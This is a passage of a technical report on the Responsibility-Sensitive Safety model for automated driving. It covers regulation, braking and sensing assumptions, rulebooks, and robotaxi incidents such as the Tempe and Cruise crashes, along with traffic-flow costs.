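International vehicle rules compare the car with a person. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but can hand control back to a driver. In the copy published by Lexploria, the regulation prohibits collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also requires the car to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another, which is almost word for word the fifth rule of RSS.

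What counts as preventable depends on a model of a human driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the regulation supplies such models for three kinds of motorway event. One is a lead car leaving the lane and revealing something slower. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the careful driver lifts off the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s², and then brakes steadily harder, reaching a deceleration of 7.59 m/s² in about 0.6 seconds.

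Under this standard, it doesn't matter who created the danger. If the model driver would have stopped behind the stationary car, the automated car must stop too, even if it would be blameless under RSS. But the model only describes how a person reacts once a hazard has appeared, and much of careful driving happens earlier, in choosing a speed and leaving a gap. The standard is also modest for a machine that can react faster than people. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the regulation expects automated cars to prevent only some of the crashes that a competent human could not prevent.

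The successor rules apply the comparison to automated driving in general. A UN forum approved them in June 2026. They require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet binding as a UN regulation. A notice dated 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the countries that have signed the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

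The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group for carmakers, wrote in February that the careful-driver standard neither defines a baseline nor specifies how a company would demonstrate that its system matches one. It asked for objective tests based on particular scenarios. In UN guidance, by contrast, an amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept and has each manufacturer explain how it applies it. A manufacturer may use a model driver, a description of good behaviour or both, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another. A manufacturer could therefore offer RSS as its account of careful driving, but it would have to add a duty to brake for a pedestrian whom the car can no longer avoid.

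## The assumptions behind the safety guarantee

Every proof about RSS makes assumptions about how hard cars brake, how quickly they respond and what their sensors detect. Hasuo points out that nobody can guarantee future safety without assumptions about other vehicles. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof no longer applies.

In the motorway example, the safe distance at 30 m/s was 42 metres, assuming a response time of half a second, guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² and a front car that brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The table below changes these assumptions one at a time. The second column gives the distance RSS would require if the engineers knew about the change. The third gives the worst-case outcome if they don't know and the car still keeps only 42 metres.

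| What changes | Safe distance | Rear car's speed when it hits the front car |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 m | No collision |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 83 m | 65 km/h |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 66 m | 61 km/h |
| The front car brakes at 12 m/s² | 61 m | 54 km/h |
| The front car stops dead | 98 m | 94 km/h |
| Both cars lose half their braking | 68 m | 46 km/h |
| Both cars are on a 10% downhill slope | 50 m | 33 km/h |

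Lowering the rear car's guaranteed braking from 6 to 4 m/s² doubles the gap to 83 metres, because the rear car needs another 41 metres to stop and the front car stops where it did before. The rear car could still brake at 4 m/s² on many wet roads and with worn tyres. But 83 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, and in busy traffic other drivers will move into it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Cautious values make the model sounder, since real traffic breaks the assumptions less often, but they also make the car drive more defensively. A car that assumes no limit on how hard the car in front can brake has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 98 metres and prevents a normal flow of traffic. They conclude that regulation should set reasonable values, because the values determine what any driver, human or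 robotic, may assume about everyone else.

Whether a crash violates the guarantee depends on whose behaviour breaks the assumption. If the front car brakes harder than assumed, RSS holds that car responsible, so the guarantee that the self-driving car won't cause accidents still holds despite the crash. The guarantee fails if the self-driving car crashes because its own brakes, response or sensors perform worse than assumed.

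### How hard the car in front can brake

A limit of 8 m/s² is low for modern cars. In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Weast lists the braking of six models, calculated from published stopping distances. All six exceed the limit, ranging from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. In the example, the safe distance behind the Porsche would be 62 metres. Weast, who worked for both Intel and Mobileye, leaves open which maximum a self-driving car should assume.

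One way to make the assumption true is to limit how hard cars may brake, and RSS does forbid cars to exceed the limit. But a car that brakes less hard needs more room to stop when something is in the way. From 14 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12.3 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 12 m/s² needs 8.2. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that too strict a limit would cause more crashes of other kinds, such as single-car crashes. New tyres, better brakes and even a driver's leg strength can also make a car brake harder after it leaves the factory. And a car can stop without using its brakes. If a boulder falls onto the road and the front car hits it, the "stops dead" row of the table applies to the rear car.

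### Friction, slopes and bends

The car's own braking depends on the road as much as on the brakes. Tyres can push against the road with a force of at most μ times the force pressing the car onto it, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a downhill slope at angle θ, gravity also pulls the car forward, so the hardest possible braking is

g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.8 m/s². On a flat road, a guarantee of 6 m/s² requires μ to be at least 0.61. On a 10% slope with μ at 0.1, roughly the grip of ice, the result is zero, and the car slides down without slowing. Koopman and colleagues add that μ can exceed 1 for some materials, so physics alone puts no firm ceiling on the front car's braking either.

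Bends also reduce the grip available for braking, because the tyres have to turn the car. At 30 m/s on a bend with a radius of 250 metres, turning takes 3.6 m/s². If the tyres can supply 6 m/s² in total, only 4.8 m/s² remains for braking, since the two forces act at right angles.

The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared wheel track while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated how far apart cars would have to be in such cases, at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. They sorted both cars' braking into ranges and used the worst value in each range. These are some of their results:

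| Braking of the rear car | Front car brakes at 0.7–1.0g | Front car brakes at more than 1g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0g | 41 m | 72 m |
| 0.4–0.5g | 70 m | 102 m |
| 0.3–0.4g | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.1–0.3g | 338 m | 370 m |
| 0.05–0.1g | 695 m | 727 m |

The last column has no upper limit on braking, so the calculation assumes the front car stops instantly. Across all combinations, the distance ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres. A car that always kept the largest distance would be safe in all of them, but nobody would accept a 700-metre gap on a dry summer road.

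Even a following distance of 700 metres might not be enough. In another example, the front car slides down one side of an icy valley and partway up the other, then slides back and hits the car that was following far behind it. Other assumptions can fail partway through an emergency stop, for example if the brakes overheat or get wet in a puddle, or if a lorry spills slime eels across the road.

Koopman and colleagues also checked the distance formula. They confirmed it for ordinary situations but corrected it for cases where the rear car brakes harder than the one in front. For the earlier pair, with the rear car braking at 10 m/s² and the front car at 5 m/s², the required gap rises from zero to 2.6 metres. The correction matters if a self-driving car adjusts its assumptions to the vehicle ahead, such as a heavily loaded lorry.

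### Separate proofs for separate conditions

Their main proposal is to split a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is built for, into many small domains, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and another any hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove RSS separately for each micro-ODD, using the worst values possible within it, and the car switches between them as conditions change. If the car is outside all of them, it follows a defensive rule, usually to stop.

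The car can switch assumptions before it has direct evidence of danger. It might assume ice when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, or extra pedestrians around a stadium after a match. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would assume a child will follow and slow to a crawl. This adds the rule about the ball that the 2017 version of RSS lacks.

The uncertainty is then in the choice of micro-ODD. If the car selects "dry" on a road with black ice, the proof for dry roads is still correct but does not apply. Koopman and colleagues accept this, and argue that it is better to cleanly separate what engineers can prove from what the car has to estimate than to carry probabilities through the whole formula. They left the mathematics of switching between micro-ODDs to future work. Some conditions are also hard to observe. For example, a car might have to test its brakes from time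 to time while driving to find out how well they work.

This critique was friendly, since Weast was one of its three authors and Intel paid for the research. The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already answered part of it by allowing different values for wet roads, ice and snow. That works when the car has detected the state of the road before it has to brake, but not when the grip changes partway through the stop.

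### What happens when the sensors are wrong

RSS assumes the positions and speeds it receives are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors separately and distinguish two dangerous kinds. In a miss, the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as safe, so the proper response never begins. In a ghost, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, and the car may brake hard at speed with another car close behind. The researchers also apply their target of one in a billion hours to these errors. Testing a single system against that target would take recordings from 3.3 million cars driving for a year.

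They propose building three subsystems on different technologies and letting the majority decide whether the situation is dangerous. The vote then goes wrong only if two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at the same time. Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with a probability of at most p per hour, and two subsystems make it together with a probability of at most cp². If their errors are independent, c is 1. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so the probability of a wrong vote is at most

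6cp²

With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, this is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the target. Engineers therefore need to test each subsystem on about 100,000 hours of data, a ten-thousandth of what a single system would need.

The saving depends on c being small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it is, because the sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but rarely cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in it, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there.

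Bad weather can still make errors coincide. Suppose two subsystems each miss a danger once in 100,000 hours, and all of these misses fall in the worst 1% of hours. In those hours, each subsystem misses once in 1,000. Even if their errors are unrelated within those hours, both miss together once in a million bad hours, or once in 100 million hours overall. That is 100 times as often as if their errors were unrelated across all hours, so c is 100. If this holds for every pair and for ghosts too, the bound rises to 60 in a billion, and the subsystems would have to be almost eight times as reliable to meet the target again.

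Testing on 100,000 hours can't reveal the problem either. Two independent subsystems with this error rate would miss together once in ten billion hours, or once in 100 million with c at 100. In either case, the recordings would almost certainly contain no joint miss. So the figure of 100,000 hours rests on an engineering judgment about sensors that can't be checked with the same data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that in fog the affected sensors would report danger at high speed, so the car would slow down and a sudden stop would do less harm.

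A majority vote also needs at least three subsystems, and Mobileye's current design has only two. If the car treats a situation as dangerous whenever either subsystem does, it still rarely misses a danger, but it reacts to the ghosts from both.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry less about small measurement errors, because a policy that aims for comfort normally stays well clear of the safety limit. But a policy with a different objective, such as speed, could follow another car right at the limit, where an error of a metre matters.

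### Putting the uncertainty into the rule

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) suggests the simplest remedy, which is to assume a maximum error and add a matching margin. *PURSS* (2020), a version of RSS that accounts for perceptual uncertainty, generalises this. Perception outputs a set of scene descriptions instead of one, all credible at a chosen level of confidence. The filter permits an action only if RSS would permit it in every one of them.

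Suppose the car in the motorway example knows the distance to the car in front to within 25 centimetres and that car's speed to within 0.5 m/s. It then has to keep a measured gap of 44 metres instead of 42. If it can't tell whether the car in front is moving at all, it has to allow for the possibility that it is stationary, and the gap rises to 98 metres.

Engineers can also use this to decide which errors matter. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), an error is a potential safety risk if it makes the filter permit an action that the true scene would rule out. Mistaking a standing pedestrian for one who is walking slowly does no harm if the filter still permits the same actions.

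Collision avoidance requires very accurate perception. In an example from Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, the car must detect any obstruction in its lane and measure its distance to within 5 centimetres, at an error level of one in a billion. For telling a moving vehicle from a stationary object, the acceptable error level is one in 10,000, because the car can respond cautiously until it is sure. Czarnecki, who helped to develop PURSS, judged in 2019 that nobody could assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and that machine learning was more useful for anticipating risks further ahead.

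Later work has mostly tried to tolerate errors in learned perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee, and pairs the learned system with a second layer that engineers can verify. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller that is provably safe with perfect perception, and studies how to correct a real perception system's output, for example in rain or fog, so that the proof still holds. It aims for guarantees it calls semi-formal.

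Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, instead accept a stated risk. They enlarge the RSS distances until the probability that the true safe distance exceeds them falls below a chosen threshold. In a simulated motorway merge, they could trade safety against performance by changing the threshold. Koopman and colleagues wanted to keep this kind of calculation out of the formula because it turns a proof of safety into a statement about probability.

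Redundant sensors and perception-aware rules solve different problems. A wider margin helps when the sensors have detected another car but measured it badly. If every sensor misses that car and the system is confident that the lane is empty, none of the credible descriptions includes the car, and the filter permits the self-driving car to drive into it.

### When the map is wrong

RSS requires information about which lane each vehicle is in and who has priority, and much of this comes from a map. An error of 5 metres, or about 3%, in the position of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead can determine whether it appears to be in the lane or at the side of the road. If it is in the lane, a car approaching at 30 m/s must start braking at 3 m/s² to stop in time. If it is at the side, the car need not brake. An accurate sensor combined with an old map can produce the same mistake if roadworks have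 shifted the lanes since the last update. If the map has the priority wrong at a junction, two cars may each proceed as if the other will brake.

In the 2017 design, the map also helps convert flat camera images into distances. A fault in the map could therefore shift the position of every object the cameras see, and the two would no longer be independent sources. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed reducing such faults with updates from many ordinary cars with cameras, which would detect roadworks sooner than a small fleet of mapping vehicles.

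### Values taken from recorded driving

Researchers have used recordings of human drivers to choose more realistic values. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) describes a method that searches for the best parameters using ordinary and near-crash driving, and evaluates the result on data from Los Angeles. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* uses motorway car-following data from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study. It finds standard RSS too conservative and tests a shorter safe distance, partly by replacing the maximum acceleration in the formula. If the car in the 42-metre example held its speed during its response time instead of accelerating, the safe distance would fall to 34 metres.

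Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS library, considers a similar shortcut and rejects it. The filter would need data on every acceleration, including unintended ones such as those from rolling down a slope. If regulators adopted the RSS formulas, the car would also have to keep the full distance regardless of its planned maneuver.

*SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how other road users will move, combines chosen and estimated values. On motorways it uses a response time of 0.8 seconds, which would make the example distance 56 metres, and a sideways margin of 1 metre, compared with the 10 centimetres Intel suggests. With a 1-metre margin, two cars 2 metres wide, each in the centre of adjacent 3-metre lanes, would be too close to each other. A forecasting system can use such a margin without harm, but a filter that used it would make normal driving alongside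 another car impossible.

*SafeCast* estimates braking and acceleration limits from the recent movements of the vehicles around it. This could be dangerous in a filter, because the safety proof depends on the hardest braking drivers might ever do. Recordings are good evidence of what drivers usually do, but most drivers seldom brake as hard as they can. If the front car has not braked harder than 4 m/s² during the recording, and the filter takes this as the car's maximum, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero at 108 km/h and the corrected one gives about 4 metres.

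### Who chooses the numbers

The default values in Intel's library are a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s² and guaranteed braking of at least 4 m/s² for the self-driving car, and braking of at most 8 m/s² for the car in front. With these values the motorway gap is 116 metres, almost three times the 42 metres in the example, though the same theorem covers both gaps. Intel calls the values suggestions open to discussion. Mobileye wants industry and standards bodies to agree on them, probably with help from regulators.

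In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which sets out a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers of safety models must consider (IEEE, 2022). *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) reports that RSS "has been contributed" to the standard. A companion document, IEEE 3321, covers how developers can find values for the assumptions in a given situation, update them as the situation changes, and check the chosen values against the results. IEEE states that complying with its amended standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

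The amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and road users. According to an IEEE status report (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May, and the formal version was due over the summer. The working group then had eight voting companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye was not among them, and regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attended only occasionally, as observers. In Arizona, IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project that uses existing American driving data to find representative values for safety measures, informed by RSS.

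UN Regulation 157 uses specific numbers for its careful driver's braking, but they define how well the automated car must perform, not how hard the vehicle in front might brake.

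## Situations where the permitted actions are harmful or there are none

When another driver breaks one of the assumptions, the car can end up in a state the proofs do not cover, and it still has to act within a tenth of a second. Sometimes no action satisfies the rules. At other times an action satisfies them but does harm, or the rules forbid what a sensible driver would do.

### Three ways to run out of good options

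Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 30 m/s with traffic on both sides, and a car doing 20 m/s cuts in 4 metres ahead. The gap closes in 0.4 seconds, less than the half-second response time in the earlier examples, so no command can prevent the crash. A classical shield has no action to permit. RSS still limits the car's acceleration, but no action within those limits avoids the collision. The guarantee doesn't apply, because Hasuo counts a proper response as compliant only if it began while the safety condition held.

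In most breaches of the RSS distance, the car can still avoid a crash. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenes, compares the RSS distance with a physical limit that assumes no response time and the hardest braking each car can manage. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², a car doing 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s needs a gap of 31 metres by the physical limit and 73 metres by the RSS formula. At 50 metres the rear car has breached RSS, but braking fully at once would still prevent a crash, even if the front car also braked fully.

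At a railway level crossing, the only permitted action can be harmful. A car following a queue over the crossing may stop 3 metres behind the car in front, with its rear still on the tracks and another car close behind. With the default values in Intel's RSS library, a stationary car needs 3.3 metres of clear road before it may set off towards another stationary car. It must therefore stay where it is, although creeping forward by a metre or two would clear the tracks. The duty to evade doesn't help when a train approaches, because any evasive manoeuvre must respect the limit set by the car in front. With the parameters from the motorway example, the required distance is only 0.6 metres, so the car may move forward. Whether it can leave the tracks depends on parameters that were probably chosen for ordinary traffic.

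In other cases, waiting is safe but wrong. If a lorry has broken down on a road with a solid centre line, a shield that forbids crossing the line keeps the car behind the lorry until somebody tows the lorry away. A car at a red light with an ambulance stuck behind it should edge over the stop line, but a strict red-light rule forbids this. The shield is working correctly in both cases, since its specification contains no exception. Shashua would let a car cross a solid line to avoid a crash, but neither case involves an imminent crash.

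The published accounts of the best-known robotaxi accidents and stoppages do not identify a shield or an RSS filter as the cause. Several describe failures of simpler components that held back an action or imposed a fallback manoeuvre, and a formal filter could fail in the same ways.

### Tempe: a pause before braking

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

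| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Placed her fully in the path, with no room left to steer, and began a one-second pause |
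| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber called the pause "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The system then withheld braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits after the pause, the system slowed it only gradually, and it was designed not to use maximum braking just to soften an impact.

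The recorded speeds make it possible to estimate what each restriction cost. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and doing 70 km/h. Ignoring any delay in the brakes themselves:

| Braking from the start of the pause | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h |
| 7 m/s² at once | 28 km/h |
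| 9 m/s² at once, which police judged the road allowed | Stops after 21 metres |

Removing only the pause would therefore have achieved little. The limit on how fast braking could increase and the rule against braking for an unavoidable crash mattered more.

Action suppression was a hand-built rule with no formal specification or proof. It also did the opposite of a safety filter, because it removed hard braking from the car's options when the car needed it. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber later changed its system to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

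### San Francisco: a pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The pedestrian entered the driverless car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the car's collision checker predicted it only 0.41 seconds beforehand, and the braking command came later still. The car hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped.

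The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software misclassified as a fault in the vehicle's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

The Collision Detection Subsystem selected this manoeuvre. According to the recall notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car would either stay still after a collision or pull out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Here the subsystem wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop. Koopman points out that such a stop does not necessarily carry the least possible risk.

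A post-collision routine selected this fallback manoeuvre, and the reports do not describe it as a formal filter, but it exposes a weakness that backup controllers share. Engineers can verify that a car pulls over without hitting any vehicle in its model, but that proof does not protect a person under the car if the model cannot represent one. Braking to a halt and staying there was the right action here, but it would be dangerous on the level crossing.

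Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes the company as saying that the car would have remained stationary with the new software. Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about Cruise cars blocking traffic had influenced the original design. If so, an effort to keep cars from blocking traffic had made a much worse outcome possible.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

The best-documented stoppage since then began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the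 middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve round them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

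A confirmation procedure that depended on remote staff therefore held the cars back. Like a filter, it kept them from taking an action they could otherwise have taken. But Waymo does not attribute the delays to its trajectory-validation layer, and nothing in its account suggests that a formal rule left the cars without a permitted action.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis halted in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, where passengers were afraid to get out between the passing vehicles. No injuries were reported. The event is evidence that stopping in the lane can be a dangerous fallback, but the police did not say which system had failed, so it is unclear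 whether a filter caused the stoppage.

Some robotaxis are stranded by problems that better driving rules would not fix. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock that July ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. But Waymo's cars were also still meeting situations for which they had no scripted response, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August, when the service had reached 15 US cities.

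### Rules that yield in a fixed order

One way to handle the broken-down lorry is to list every exception in advance, such as permission to use a cycle lane to avoid a crash. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider this often impractical because too many combinations of rules can conflict. They instead rank the rules and let the car break the less important ones when it cannot satisfy them all.

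A common form of this idea is the rulebook. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rule r as a function that gives each trajectory x a number r(x) ≥ 0, which measures how badly x violates the rule. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if this condition holds:

For every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-priority rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y).

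So a trajectory may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle and several ways past it. A trajectory that causes a collision ranks last, however much progress it makes. Among those that get past safely with similar progress, the one that returns the car to its lane afterwards ranks highest.

The order of the rules is easy to get wrong, because in a strict ranking the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Suppose that waiting behind the lorry would delay the car by ten minutes, while passing it would mean spending four seconds across the solid line, with no risk of collision either way. The car waits if the line rule ranks above progress. With the opposite order it passes, but it would also cross the line to save a single second behind a slow cyclist.

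Rounding can soften this. Halder and colleagues divide each violation into levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading position. In a simplified decimal version, the first digit stands for collisions, the second for delay and the third for crossing the line:

| Situation | Wait | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry, ten-minute delay | 090 | 004 |
| Cyclist, one-second delay | 000 | 004 |

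The car chooses the option with the lower number, so it passes the lorry and waits behind the cyclist. The levels were combined so that an ordinary optimiser could solve the problem, and rounding away trivial delays is a useful side effect. The evidence comes from numerical experiments, including complex driving scenarios, not from road trials.

Some rules may have no agreed order of priority. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. A rulebook can leave such rules unranked, but it may then have several best trajectories and no way to choose between them.

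The correct ranking of rules can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving systems against ranked rules, notes that an ambulance on duty may put progress above the lane rules and drive against traffic. At a crowded junction, making the car's intentions clear may deserve a higher rank than usual. A car that switches between rankings has to recognise which situation it is in. If it mistakes a queue at a red light for a row of broken-down vehicles, the ranking that lets it get past a lorry blocking its lane sends it into the oncoming lane.

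Looking further ahead can avoid some of these conflicts. In an example from *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car starts to overtake a long lorry on a two-lane road. Each step complies with the rules until the car nears a traffic sign and has too little room either to finish overtaking or to return to its lane. A planner that anticipates the sign would not start to overtake. A shield's winning region gives the same protection, provided the model includes the sign.

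### Recovering after a breach

If a car cuts in without causing a crash, the self-driving car has to get back to a safe distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the other driver moves in 20 metres ahead, less than half the 42 metres that RSS requires. The duty to evade requires a manoeuvre that ends the danger within a set planning time, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not specify how long that is.

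The safe distance shrinks as the self-driving car slows down, so the car does not have to open the gap to 42 metres. If the other car holds its speed and the self-driving car brakes at 6 m/s², the distance is safe again after about 0.6 seconds, when the gap is 21 metres and the self-driving car is travelling at 26 m/s. At 2 m/s², reaching a safe distance takes about 1.7 seconds. Braking harder shortens the time during which a sudden stop ahead could cause a crash, but it gives the driver behind less time to react. Neither option guarantees safety before the distance is safe again.

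The best recent evidence on recovery comes from a test of a planner rather than an RSS filter. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the driving software Autoware Universe faced 108 cut-ins without a collision, including two in which the vehicles already overlapped lengthwise at the start. The assessment rated 98 of the 108 responses "ultra-conservative" for the time to collision they preserved. In every run, the software then took 13.9 to 15.3 seconds to regain its speed. The assessment classes this as normal, but a car that recovered this slowly would hardly ever reach its intended speed on a motorway with a cut-in every fifteen seconds.

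### Asking a person

Remote staff can use judgment where a fixed rule can't, for example when they see through the car's cameras that a lorry has broken down or that an ambulance needs room. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, even if it blocks the road.

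Waiting for a remote operator works badly when many cars need help at once. If 1,500 cars each send one request and 50 operators each take 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits 15 minutes. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so the staffing figures are invented. A power cut can also break the connection between cars and operators. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights.

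Waymo has responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This shortens the queue of requests to remote staff, but it also leaves more decisions to the software, a risk the remote checks were meant to reduce. A safety driver in the car would avoid both the queue and the reliance on a network, and Koopman believes that one could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. However, a safety driver has to be watching the road, and the one in Tempe looked up only about one second before the impact.

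In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with a larger emergency such as an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads, cut communications and put out traffic lights at once, when ambulances and fire engines would most need the cars to move aside.

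## What filters cost in traffic flow, progress and learning

On a day without emergencies, the most visible cost of a filter is the empty road in front of the car. The traffic a lane can carry depends on the speed and on how much road each car takes up:

vehicles per hour = 3,600 × speed ÷ (gap + car length)

At 30 m/s, with cars 5 metres long, the 42-metre gap from the motorway example gives about 2,300 vehicles per lane per hour. If the engineers count on only 4 m/s² of braking from their own car, the gap grows to 83 metres and the flow falls to about 1,200. Slowing down recovers some of the loss, because the braking part of the RSS distance shrinks faster than the speed does:

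| Parameters | Flow at 108 km/h | Highest possible flow |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway example (42 m) | 2,300 | 2,500, at 59 km/h |
| The same with 4 m/s² of own braking (83 m) | 1,200 | 1,700, at 34 km/h |
| Defaults in Intel's library (116 m) | 900 | 1,100, at 41 km/h |

With the cautious values, a motorway full of filtered cars would carry the most traffic at the speed of a town street. With the first set of values, a lane of filtered cars would carry more than the roughly 1,700 vehicles an hour possible when every driver keeps the two-second gap that instructors teach. But many drivers leave a shorter gap.

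All these figures are upper limits, since they assume that every car keeps exactly its minimum distance. They also assume that every car has the filter. If one car in ten kept 83 metres and the rest kept 42, the flow would fall by only 8%. A driver from the next lane would often move into the longer gap. The road would then lose less capacity, but the filtered car would have to drop back again, delaying its passengers.

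Mobileye has always maintained that RSS does not impede traffic flow. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) promised to eliminate accidents without reducing throughput. They point out that lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by about two thirds, whereas an RSS-based braking system slows only drivers who come too close to someone. This is a fair argument against blanket speed limits, but the paper contains no traffic simulation or flow figures, and how often the system would intervene in dense traffic depends on the parameters in the table.

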